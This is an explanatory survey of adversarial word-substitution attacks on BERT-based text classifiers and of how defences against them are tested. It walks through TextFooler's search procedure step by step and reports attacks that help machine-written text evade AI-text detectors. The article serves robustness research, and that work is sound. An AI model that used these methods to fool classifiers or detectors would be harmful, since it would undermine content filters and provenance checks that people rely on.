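# Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in testing defences for text classifiers

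## Text classifiers, the attacks on them and the defences

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies use them to filter spam, flag abusive comments and sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers in the research on attacks and defences are small compared with today's chatbots. The typical one is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, whose base version has about 110 million parameters. Researchers train the pretrained model further on labelled texts so that it gives a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction.

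These classifiers do well on ordinary text but often do badly on text that someone has altered to cause errors. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BERT-based sentiment classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rates it as negative with 100% confidence when "perfect" is changed to "spotless". Researchers call the altered sentence an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an adversarial attack. A defence is whatever the builder adds or changes to prevent such errors. Below, "original model" means the classifier without the defence, and "defended model" means the whole system as people would use it, including any retraining, filter, rewriter or voting step.

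To test a defence, an evaluator usually attacks a few hundred or a few thousand texts and counts the errors that the defence prevents. The count depends heavily on which model the attack runs against, when its search ends, and whether anyone redesigned it for that defence.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let F be the classifier and x a text that F labels correctly, with true label y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example for F if

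F(x′) ≠ y, and Cᵢ(x, x′) holds for every constraint C₁, …, Cₙ.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed essentially this definition to standardise a literature in which each attack came with its own definition of success. Its version also covers other goals, such as producing one particular wrong label, which researchers call a targeted attack. The constraints are necessary because the task is trivial without them. Anyone can turn a positive review into a negative one by replacing "good" with "bad", and a classifier that then changes its prediction is right to do so.

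Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates the constraint on grammar. A version full of typing errors and digits differs from the original in too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect that somebody has tampered with it.

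Attacks run too many times for a person to check whether each changed text kept its meaning, so they rely on automatic checks. The most common uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are. These checks are imperfect. Morris and colleagues found that one popular attack's recorded successes included changing a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

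The definition includes F, so a text is adversarial for a particular model. A text that fools the original model may not fool the defended one.

### A greedy attack, step by step

If each word of a 20-word review has 50 possible substitutes, there are about 10³⁴ altered versions of the review, so no attack can try them all. The standard shortcut is greedy search, which changes one word at a time, takes the best change available and never goes back. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack of this kind. TextFooler is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sends texts to the model and receives probabilities, but needs no access to the inside of the model.

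1. Rank the words. Delete each word wᵢ in turn, send the shortened text to the model, and record how far the probability of the true label falls: I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ). If the deletion by itself changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's probability to the score. Leave out function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them wrecks the grammar.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors built for that purpose, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Discard those that are a different part of speech. Put each of the rest into the sentence, and discard any that push the sentence similarity below a preset threshold.
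3. Send the surviving versions to the model. If any of them changes the predicted label, return the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. The attack has succeeded.
4. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the true label's probability the most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word in the ranking. If the words run out, the attack has failed on this text.

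As an invented example, suppose a model gives "a warm, funny and engaging film" a 0.96 probability of being positive. Removing "engaging" lowers this to 0.71, removing "funny" to 0.80 and removing "warm" to 0.90, so the importance scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.06. The attack starts with "engaging". No substitute changes the label, but "appealing" lowers the probability to 0.84, so the attack keeps it. Replacing "funny" with "comical" then lowers the probability to 0.46. There are only two labels, so the prediction is now negative, and the attack returns "a warm, comical and appealing film" without trying to replace "warm". Because 0.46 is only just below 0.5, a different model may still label the same text positive.

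In 2019 Jin and colleagues ran this simple procedure on 1,000 test texts per dataset. On MR, a set of short movie reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, it changed about one word in six and queried the model 166 times per text. On the much longer reviews of the IMDB dataset, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing only 6.1% of the words but making 1,134 queries per text.

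A greedy search can miss adversarial examples that exist. When it fails on a text, the evaluator has learned that this search, with these synonyms, found nothing, and a better search might still succeed. So the accuracy left after an attack is at best an upper limit on the accuracy that would survive the strongest attack within the same constraints. (Attacks that break the constraints, like the motorbike, push the figure in the other direction.)

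Four other attacks are common in tests of defences, and all use the same loop of ranking and substituting. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for that position in the unmasked sentence. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the word and has BERT fill the gap, and can also insert new words next to existing ones. PWWS, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), draws synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and swaps names for other names of the same type. It orders the words by the probability drop from each word's best substitute, weighted by the word's own importance. TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mostly misspells words: it inserts a space, deletes a letter, swaps two neighbouring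 letters or puts in a lookalike character ("fo0lish"). People often class it as a character-level attack, but its fifth edit replaces the whole word.

None of these attacks is simply the strongest. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE with replacements alone left BERT with 44.05% accuracy on MR, against 30.74% for TextFooler, while BAE with both replacements and insertions reduced it to 19.21%. The same attack can also produce different results in different papers. Jin and colleagues had reported 11.5% for TextFooler on the same kind of model and the same dataset, well below Garg and Ramakrishnan's 30.74%. The two teams trained their classifiers separately and may have set the similarity limits differently.

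Most evaluators take these attacks from TextAttack, an open-source Python toolkit introduced in the paper of the same name. It breaks every attack into four parts: a goal function that defines success, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that picks among them. The 2020 release included 16 attacks, half of which used greedy search with word ranking. The toolkit made results far easier to reproduce, but I think it also led the field to keep using the same attacks.

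Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark of defences, note that TextAttack contains only attacks developed before 2021, but they still used TextFooler and TextBugger. TextFooler still cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91.54% to 6.59% on SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences. *destroR* (2025), on classifiers for Bangla, also treats TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines. One newer attack, in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), drops the fixed ranking and makes the choice of words part of the search.

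### Four families of defence

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. The builder attacks the model during training, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this as the model changes. In a small experiment in the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on 3,000 sentences from SST-2. Training against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 77.30% to 61.85%. Some variants disturb the model's internal word vectors instead of searching for replacement words, which takes much less computation. Wang and Lin also cover related methods that use no adversarial examples and train the model to be less confident. For testing purposes, these methods belong with adversarial training because they also produce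 a new classifier with new weights.

Rewriting defences clean the text before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. The simplest example is a spellchecker. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) presents a more ambitious one, ATINTER, a language model that learns to turn adversarial texts back into the originals. Its training data include partly altered texts from intermediate steps of TextFooler's search, as well as unaltered texts that it should leave as they are. Because the rewriter is separate from the classifier, developers can put it in front of classifiers it wasn't trained to protect.

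In a voting defence, the system makes many random variants of the input, classifies each one, and combines the answers. SAFER makes its variants by swapping in random synonyms, and Sample Shielding by keeping random portions of the text. This is meant to remove an attacker's carefully placed substitution from most of the variants. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary text, because the random changes sometimes remove words the classifier needs. Gupta and colleagues found that Sample Shielding did well at classifying news by topic, where almost any part of an article indicates the topic, but fell close to chance on unaltered texts in a task that requires comparing two sentences.

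The last family of defences is meant to detect altered texts and reject them. A second model estimates whether someone has tampered with the input, and the system either refuses to label suspicious texts or passes them to a person. ADFAR is a hybrid that uses such a detector but applies random substitutions to the flagged texts and then classifies them. A rejection is neither a correct label nor a wrong one, so evaluators have to state how they count it. They also have to count the ordinary texts that the detector rejects by mistake.

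### Measures whose names mislead

Three measures are common in the literature. Suppose the model labels A of N test texts correctly before the attack and B of the N correctly after it.

- Clean accuracy = A / N
- Accuracy under attack = B / N
- Attack success rate = (A − B) / A

The attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, so the attack success rate is a fraction of the correctly classified texts, while accuracy is a fraction of all texts. Accuracy under attack therefore equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

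If a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack turns 540 of those into errors, clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 36%, and the attack's success rate is 540/900, or 60%. Gupta and colleagues report "adversarial accuracy", which they define as 100 minus the success rate. For this model that is 40%, although the model labels only 36% of the texts correctly under attack. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a real example with a similar gap. An LSTM classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded on 128 of these. The remaining 29 are 14.5% of all the reviews, but 18.5% of those attacked.

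A difference of four percentage points may seem small, but the problem grows when a defence lowers clean accuracy, because "adversarial accuracy" does not penalise the defended model for texts it gets wrong before the attack begins. The table shows how large this effect can be for the LSTM from the adversarial training experiment, using its accuracies under a misspelling attack that was not used in training. The last two rows are calculated from the formulas, assuming that the clean and attacked figures cover the same texts.

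| | Worked example | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, trained against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 77.30% | 61.85% |
| Accuracy under attack | 36% | 59.01% | 52.60% |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| 100 minus success rate | 40% | 76.3% | 85.0% |

The training lowered the LSTM's accuracy under attack from 59.01% to 52.60% but raised its "adversarial accuracy" from 76.3% to 85.0% in the same run. A reader comparing two papers should therefore first check how each defines its metric and, where the clean accuracy is available, convert everything to accuracy under attack.

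### Static, re-run and tailored attacks

Evaluators can test a defence with a static evaluation, a re-run attack or a tailored attack. In a static evaluation, the evaluator runs a standard attack once against the original model, saves the adversarial examples, and tests the defended model on them. In a re-run attack, she runs the same attack afresh on every text, using the defended model to answer its queries. In a tailored attack, someone studies the defence and redesigns the attack's goal, search or limits to beat it. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) distinguishes the first two, calling them Static Attack Evaluation and Targeted Attack Evaluation, and criticises some authors for not specifying which they used. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make the classic case for tailored attacks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Non-adaptive testing is necessary because a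 defence that fails against an attack that ignores it is broken, but passing such a test proves little. Researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings against earlier defences, so these attacks may fail against a new defence even when adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider non-adaptive testing "of very limited utility".

The usual example is gradient masking, where a defence distorts the gradients that an attack follows. The attack then fails, but an attacker who knows about the distortion can find another way to cause the same errors. By this standard, even re-running an attack against the defended classifier is an inadequate test, because the tester has not considered why the attack might fail.

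Real attackers often know nothing about the defence. Carlini and colleagues still argue, following a principle from cryptography, that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only small things they can easily replace, such as a key. That may be too strict for a spam filter. But attackers' ignorance is a weaker argument for static evaluation than it seems, because an attacker who can query the deployed system gets answers from the defended model whether or not he knows there is a defence. A static evaluation represents an attacker who can experiment on the original model but gets no feedback from the deployed one.

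The word "adaptive" also has more than one meaning. In the sense above, an adaptive attack takes the defence into account, and in the strict sense someone has redesigned it for that defence. But a search method can also be adaptive in the everyday sense that each step depends on the results so far. *PivotAttack* (2026), for instance, works with a model that returns only its predicted label. It finds the words that keep the label from changing by using a multi-armed bandit, a method that shifts its trials towards whatever has worked before. This adapts the search without requiring knowledge of any defence. When a paper has "adaptive" in its title, it therefore helps to check what the attack adapts to.

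## Choosing which model to attack: the original or the defended one

An attack such as TextFooler needs a model to query. An evaluator testing a defence can have it query either the original model or the defended one, and this choice can change the reported accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

### Two procedures, two numbers

The attack queries the original model, F, in a static evaluation and the defended model, G, in a re-run attack. The evaluator scores G in both cases.

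Write A(M, x) for the text that the attack returns when model M answers its queries about x. If the search fails, or if M already labels x wrongly, A returns x unaltered. For N test texts with true labels y, the two accuracies are

- static accuracy: S = (number of texts for which G(A(F, x)) = y) / N
- re-run accuracy: R = (number of texts for which G(A(G, x)) = y) / N

| | Static evaluation | Re-run attack |
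|---|---|---|
| Model that answers the queries | Original | Defended |
| Model that the evaluator scores | Defended | Defended |
| What the number estimates | How often old adversarial examples still work | How often this attack can find new ones |
| Cost of testing one more defence | One query per text | One full search per text |

An adversarial example made against one model transfers if it also fools another. S is higher when fewer old examples transfer to G.

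Ideally an evaluator would also know V, the share of texts that G labels correctly in every version the constraints allow. V can't be higher than S or R, because each of those is measured on only one version of each text. R is usually lower than S and therefore the better estimate of V, but R can be higher, because a greedy search against G can miss an old example that still works.

In a hypothetical test of 100 texts, the original model labels 90 correctly, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 80 of those 90, leaving an accuracy under attack of 10%. The builder then retrains the model, and the new model labels the same 90 unaltered texts correctly.

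| Group of texts | Number | Correct on replay | Correct after re-run | Correct in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old example still works | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Old example no longer works | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack on the original model failed | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 15 | 12 |

In the static evaluation, retraining appears to raise accuracy under attack from 10% to 70%, but accuracy is 15% when the attack is re-run on the retrained model. The re-run attack finds new adversarial examples for 55 of the 60 texts behind the apparent gain. On three texts, the re-run search failed although the old example still fools the model. An evaluator with both sets of results should count those three as errors, which lowers accuracy to 12%.

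### Why retraining raises the static figure so easily

The attack on the invented film review in the previous section stopped at "a warm, comical and appealing film", which the model rated 0.46 positive. If further training raised that rating to 0.53, the old example would no longer work. But an attack that queries the new model would continue to the next word, replace "warm" with "cosy", and perhaps lower the rating to 0.48.

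The decision boundary is the set of texts on which the model is evenly split between labels. Standard attacks stop soon after crossing it, so their examples tend to lie close to it. A small shift of the boundary can therefore put many of these examples back on the correct side. Other texts lie close to the new boundary, but a static evaluation cannot find them because it tests only one of the vast number of possible versions of each review.

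Retraining is especially prone to this because it shifts the probabilities of all texts, including in ways the builder may not have intended. A defence that doesn't change the classifier, such as a rewriter, can change an old example's label only by changing its text.

If this account is right, retraining without a defence should also raise the static figure. *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, a 2020 preprint published in 2021, includes this experiment. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with longer pretraining on more text) on SST-2 and IMDB, attacked each with PWWS and TextFooler, and saved the results. They then retrained the models, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the attacked models and for one new seed of each.

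| Model | Dataset | Clean | TextFooler, replayed | TextFooler, re-run | PWWS, replayed | PWWS, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | SST-2 | 92.04 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 19.17 | 19.17 |
| BERT, new seed | SST-2 | 91.10 | 45.36 | 3.46 | 44.98 | 18.73 |
| BERT, original | IMDB | 97.34 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 23.36 | 23.36 |
| BERT, new seed | IMDB | 96.72 | 76.64 | 1.64 | 69.88 | 25.61 |
| RoBERTa, original | IMDB | 97.75 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 15.98 | 15.98 |
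| RoBERTa, new seed | IMDB | 97.54 | 77.46 | 3.48 | 65.57 | 27.46 |

The IMDB test used 488 reviews. The BERT trained with a new seed labelled 374 of the saved adversarial texts correctly, but when TextFooler queried it directly, it labelled only 8 reviews correctly. Although nobody had tried to make this model robust, it would have looked like one of the best defences in the literature if tested only on the saved texts.

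The same numbers give a rough estimate of how often adversarial examples transfer. TextFooler had fooled the original BERT on 458 IMDB reviews, and the new BERT got 114 of the 488 saved texts wrong. Up to 30 of those errors could be on reviews with no successful attack to transfer, so between 84 and 114 of the 458 examples transferred, or 18% to 25%. The same calculation for the short sentences of SST-2 gives 47% to 63%. The size of the illusion therefore depends on the dataset, so a correction worked out on one dataset can't be applied to another.

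The paper also sorts earlier work by procedure. The static evaluations include Ren and colleagues' PWWS paper, the training method InfoBERT, the text generator CAT-Gen, and studies of grammatical errors, word inflections and machine translation. The re-run evaluations include the BERT-Attack paper and two papers on certified training, which aims to prove that no permitted substitution changes the label. PWWS and BERT-Attack are both standard attacks, but the papers behind them used different procedures. The researchers had to email the authors to find out which procedure some other papers had used, and they blame confusion between the two for conflicting conclusions about which defences work.

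### Defended models scored both ways

New seeds are a control, but the comparison matters more for models that someone has tried to defend. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* states that after adversarial training, BERT and RoBERTa did well on replayed examples but still did poorly when the attacks were re-run, though it gives numbers only for the re-run attacks. Adding adversarial examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 1.64% to 3.07% on IMDB and from 2.97% to 9.01% on SST-2.

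The paper concludes that this kind of training is "actually ineffective" under re-run attacks, which seems too strong given its own results. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics, the same training raised RoBERTa's accuracy under a re-run TextFooler attack from 25.53% to 44.61%. The paper's own method, which did better still, also trains on blends of two examples, mixing their internal representations and their labels in the same random proportion. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 6.35% to 51.84%, so some defences still show a benefit when the attack is re-run.

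Accuracy under attack can vary widely between training seeds. Under a re-run PWWS attack on IMDB, three RoBERTa models that differed only in their seeds kept 15.98%, 27.46% and 17.21% accuracy. A defended model's gain of a few points over a single undefended model may therefore be due to the seed rather than the defence.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) reports results for one defended BERT from attacks on the original model and from attacks on the defended one. The defence, A2T, trains for one epoch (a pass through the training data) on ordinary texts and then for three more with fresh adversarial examples. Before each of those three, it attacks the current model on training texts until it has new examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. It saves computation by ranking words by the gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one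 backward pass through the model, instead of deleting each word in turn and querying the model each time.

For the static figure, they took 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT and ran them on the defended one. For the re-run figure, they ran a new attack on 1,000 random test texts. The table shows their results for TextFooler. Yelp is a set of business reviews. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

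| Dataset | Old examples the defended model labels correctly | Attack success rate, ordinary BERT | Attack success rate, defended BERT, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.96% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp | 87.17% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| MR | 57.56% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI | 41.99% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

Yoo and Qi chose those 1,000 texts because the ordinary model got them wrong, so its baseline score had to be 0%. They describe the static result as a great improvement on that baseline, but almost any other model would also score above 0%. The reseeded models' scores suggest that on IMDB it might score much higher.

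The columns have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. On IMDB, the defended model's clean accuracy was 94.49%. If 66.0% of the attacks on correctly labelled texts succeeded, the model still labelled about 32% of all texts correctly after the attack. Replaying the old attack's examples implies a figure of at least 75%, because that attack had succeeded on about 80% of all texts and the defended model labelled 94% of those correctly. The undefended model's figure was about 14%, so the defence helped on IMDB, but by far less than the replayed examples suggest.

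On Yelp, the defence appears to help under one procedure but not the other. The defended model correctly labelled 87% of the old examples, yet TextFooler's success rate rose by two points, a difference small enough to be chance. The result also depends on the attack. When Yoo and Qi ran PSO, which searches using a population of altered texts, its success rate on IMDB fell from 43.8% to 16.5%. The defended model also labelled 87% of the old PSO examples correctly, so its static score was similar to the one on Yelp, where the defence brought no real gain against TextFooler.

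### Which attacker each procedure represents

In a static evaluation, the attacker has the original model but gets no feedback from the deployed one. This is realistic because builders often start from public models and datasets. An attacker who lacks an exact copy can train a similar model, called a surrogate, refine his text against it, and send the text to the real system once.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, measured how much such an attacker loses by working offline. The target classifier labelled text as "human" or "machine", and the attacker tried to make machine-written text pass as human. Their attack, GREATER-A, succeeded on 96.58% of texts when it could query the target, and on 69.11% when it queried a surrogate instead. The target had no defence in either case, so the loss of 27 points came from the difference between the two models. Another attack,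 T-PGD, did better offline (62.40%) than with queries (49.90%), but the offline version rewrites the whole text, so the two versions may not have been equally limited in how much they could change.

A standard static test probably overstates how well the defence works, even against an offline attacker. The attacker knows that the deployed model may differ from his copy, so he has no reason to stop at the first text that barely fools the copy.

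A second attacker can query the deployed system. Li and colleagues tested this case against GPTZero, a commercial detector whose architecture and training data they didn't know. With at most 200 queries per text, GREATER-A evaded it every time, using about 43 queries on average. A re-run attack represents this attacker if it uses only the information the real system returns. TextFooler needs probabilities, so if the deployed system returns only a label, the evaluator should choose an attack that needs only labels.

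A tailored attack represents an attacker who also knows how the defence works. The value of this knowledge probably varies with the defence. A retrained model is still an ordinary classifier with new weights, so a re-run attack may come fairly close to a tailored one. A detector, a rewriter or a random vote adds a separate component that a tailored attack can target.

### The case for static tests

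The best argument for static evaluation is that it saves time. Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds, nearly five hours, for 1,000 IMDB reviews against a BERT model. At that speed, the full test set of 25,000 reviews would take five days for each defence. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* used 488 reviews because the full set was prohibitively slow. Attacks take even longer against good defences, because searches that fail run longest. In Li and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler averaged 691 queries per text against the undefended detector and 1,397 against the defended one. With saved examples, testing a further defence takes one query per text.

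Saved examples also let two laboratories test on identical texts. People need to check only once whether each text kept its meaning, whereas re-running the attack produces a new set to check for every model. Saved examples can also be used when the attack cannot be run on the defended system. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, for example, a rival defence called OUTFOX relies on a closed commercial language model, and the results table leaves its cells for query-based attacks empty. Saved examples could have filled those cells, though with weaker evidence.

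An evaluator who has to rely on static tests can at least add the control from the seed experiment by retraining the original model with a new seed and no defence, replaying the same examples on it, and counting only the defence's improvement over that score. For BERT on IMDB, the control scored 76.64% on replayed TextFooler examples, with a clean accuracy of 96.72%, so a defence could add only about 20 points. Even with this control, replaying old examples does not show how many new ones an attacker would find by querying the system.

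### Reading the procedure out of two 2025 papers

Recent papers don't always name their procedure, so readers may have to infer it. *Iron Sharpens Iron* gives good evidence that its six query-based attacks were re-run against each defended detector. Its own detector, GREATER-D, trains alongside an attack, GREATER-A, and each training step updates the two in turn. The results table lists a different average number of queries for every defended detector, which would make no sense if the researchers had replayed saved texts. The note on OUTFOX also suggests re-running, since a closed model is an obstacle only if the attack has to run against it.

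The other 11 rows of the table cover methods that don't query the detector, such as paraphrasing, typing errors, emojis and swapping words into other languages. For these, using static or re-run attacks makes little difference, because the altered text doesn't depend on which detector is used. The headline average attack success rate of 5.53% combines these methods, which averaged 1.78%, with the six that do query the detector, which averaged 12.42%. The second average is more relevant to an attacker with query access, as is the 46.08% success rate of GREATER-A, one of the six, even though the detector had trained against it.

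The mixture also distorts the comparison with earlier defences. The abstract claims an advantage of 0.67 points over the best of them, OUTFOX, but OUTFOX's average of 6.20% covers only the 11 methods without queries. On those methods GREATER-D's average is 1.78%, so in this comparison the abstract's figure understates GREATER-D's advantage.

An ablation in the same paper may help explain why retraining on old examples achieves so little. When Li and colleagues trained the detector on a fixed set of adversarial texts, paraphrasing still fooled it 34.08% of the time after six epochs. When they updated the attack throughout training, the rate was 3.45%. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* had found the opposite on SST-2, where generating new examples at every epoch lowered RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.80% to 7.69%. The paper suggests this may be because a half-trained model yields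 easy examples. The tasks and tests differ too much to say which result is more typical.

The second paper is harder to read. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train models to react less to small changes in their inputs. They compute a growth bound matrix M, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input coordinate j. If synonym swaps shift the inputs by δ, output i can then move by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. Training minimises

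(1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × ΣᵢΣⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where β sets the balance between accuracy and stability.

On IMDB, with BERT supplying the word representations, the defended model's reported accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, compared with 10.3% for an undefended BERT and 84.4% for the best competing defence in the comparison. The defended model's clean accuracy was 92.1%, so the attack lowered it by only 1.5 points.

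How impressive the 90.6% is depends almost entirely on which model the attacks queried, and Bouri and Saoud don't state this. They write that they generated adversarial examples from 1,000 random test texts "from each dataset", which could mean they used one saved set for all models. But they also explain that search-driven attacks have difficulty finding effective changes against a less sensitive model, which makes sense only if the attacks queried the defended model. That reading seems more likely, though the wording doesn't settle it. The result would be extraordinary if the attacks were re-run against the defended model, since the mixing method reached 51.84% with RoBERTa, but unremarkable if the examples were a saved set, since an undefended BERT with a new seed reached 76.64%.

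Bouri and Saoud also claim in their introduction 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points above an earlier certified method, but those numbers match their table of accuracies under the PSO attack. A certificate proves that no permitted change can alter the label, so it gives a lower limit on V, while accuracy under attack gives an upper limit, whichever model the attack queried. Bouri and Saoud have published their code, so a reader can check which model their attack runs against.

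## Choosing when the attack stops

Standard attacks such as TextFooler stop at the first altered text that changes the predicted label. Stopping there saves queries and limits the number of changed words, which helps the text keep its meaning.

Stopping at the first wrong label does no harm if the attack queries the whole defended model and that model always gives the same answer to the same text. The attack has already succeeded, and the attacker gains nothing by raising the probability of the wrong label from 51% to 95%. A re-run attack on an ordinary retrained classifier can therefore stop at the first error. If the model makes random choices, however, the error may not recur.

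The stopping point matters when the adversarial text is then tested on a defence that the attack never queried, such as a detector, a rewriter or, in a static evaluation, a retrained model. An attack that stops as soon as the original model's prediction changes leaves the text close to that model's decision boundary. The defence can therefore seem effective even though the attack could easily have continued changing the text.

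### A worked example

Suppose a two-label classifier adds up the evidence for the true label and turns the total, z, into that label's probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A review starts at z = +3.0. The attack can make four substitutions, which lower z by 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and it starts with the largest. This example assumes that their effects add up, although real substitutions interact.

| Substitutions made | Evidence for the true label | Probability of the wrong label |
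|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | 5% |
| 1 | +1.6 | 17% |
| 2 | +0.4 | 40% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | −1.3 | 79% |

With early stopping, the attack returns the text with three substitutions. If a rewriter undoes any one of them, the total rises above zero and the right label returns. With all four substitutions in place, undoing one restores the label only if it is the largest, which is one case in four. A rewriter that usually repairs a single word would therefore look much more effective against the text with three substitutions than against the text with four.

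The fourth substitution also helps the attack keep working after the model is retrained. If retraining shifts the score by 0.6 towards the true label, the text with three substitutions moves to +0.1 and no longer works, but the text with four moves to −0.7 and still works.

An evaluator can make the attack continue by requiring a minimum probability for the wrong label. With two labels, a minimum of 0.7 corresponds to a total of about −0.85, and 0.9 to about −2.2. The four substitutions reach the 0.7 minimum but not the 0.9 minimum, so an attack with the higher minimum would count as a failure on this review, even though it had found two texts that the classifier gets wrong.

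An attack that requires a margin during its search can still return a text that the model only narrowly mislabels. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, describe an attack that uses the model's gradients to learn a probability distribution over altered texts. Its loss is max(φ_y − φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_y is the model's raw score for the true label, φ_k is the highest score for any other label, and κ is the required margin. The loss reaches zero only when the wrong label leads by at least κ. But the attack then samples texts from this distribution and stops at the first one that the model mislabels, however small the margin. An evaluator who wants examples far from the boundary has to check the margin of the returned text.

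### A detector that benefits from early stopping

The best evidence on stopping points concerns detectors. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark for detectors and a new detector, robust density estimation (RDE). (This is not the Yoo of Yoo and Qi.) RDE works on the classifier's internal representation of a text, which in BERT is a list of 768 numbers.

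1. Take the representations of 8,000 training texts and compress each to 100 numbers, keeping the directions in which the texts differ most.
2. For each label, fit a Gaussian distribution to the texts that carry it. Base the fit on the most tightly packed subset, so that outliers don't distort it.
3. Classify each new text and compute how likely its representation is under the distribution for the predicted label. Flag the text if the likelihood is low.

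A text that has only just crossed the boundary tends to lie between the clusters for the two labels, so its likelihood is low. A text that the classifier mislabels with confidence probably lies well inside the wrong cluster, where RDE is less likely to flag it.

The benchmark contains examples from four attacks on four datasets and four classifiers. Yoo and colleagues generated them in advance because attacking 5,000 IMDB texts could take up to 44 hours with the slowest attack. They scored detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Random guessing would score 50%. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. But all these examples came from attacks that stopped at the classifier's first error.

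*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that RDE mostly caught examples near the decision boundary, where the classifier's two highest probabilities are close together, and often took the others for ordinary text. The paper also tested MSP, a very simple detector that flags a text when the classifier's highest probability is low and uses no other information. On early-stopped examples against BERT, MSP caught a larger share than RDE in nine of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, which is further evidence that much of RDE's success depended on the examples being close to the boundary.

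### The far-boundary test

To remove this shortcut, Yin and colleagues added one condition to the definition of an adversarial example:

p(F(x′) | x′) ≥ ε,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to its wrong label. They called the results far-boundary examples. They set ε at 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG News and at 0.7 for SNLI, so that the classifier would be about as confident on average about the adversarial texts as about the unaltered ones. The attacks were TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger and a misspelling attack known as Pruthi, and the classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa.

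Yin and colleagues compared RDE and MSP with four other detectors. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (here GPT-2). FGWS replaces rare words with common ones and flags the text if the classifier's probability changes a lot. DIST, which they built as a baseline, compares a text's distance from training texts that have its predicted label to its distance from those that have other labels. ADDMU, their own proposal, combines two measures of uncertainty.

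The first is model uncertainty. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units inside the network. ADDMU leaves it on at test time, runs the classifier ten times on the same text with 20% of the units off, and computes

MU(x) = the average over labels of the variance of each label's probability across the runs.

The second is data uncertainty. ADDMU makes 100 copies of the text, masks between 10% and 40% of the words in each, and averages the probability lost by the originally predicted label:

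DU(x) = (1/100) Σⱼ (1 − p_y(xⱼ)), where y is the label predicted for x.

These settings are for BERT on single texts, and those for SNLI and RoBERTa differed slightly. The idea is that a classifier may be confident about an adversarial text but change its prediction when the text or the network is perturbed.

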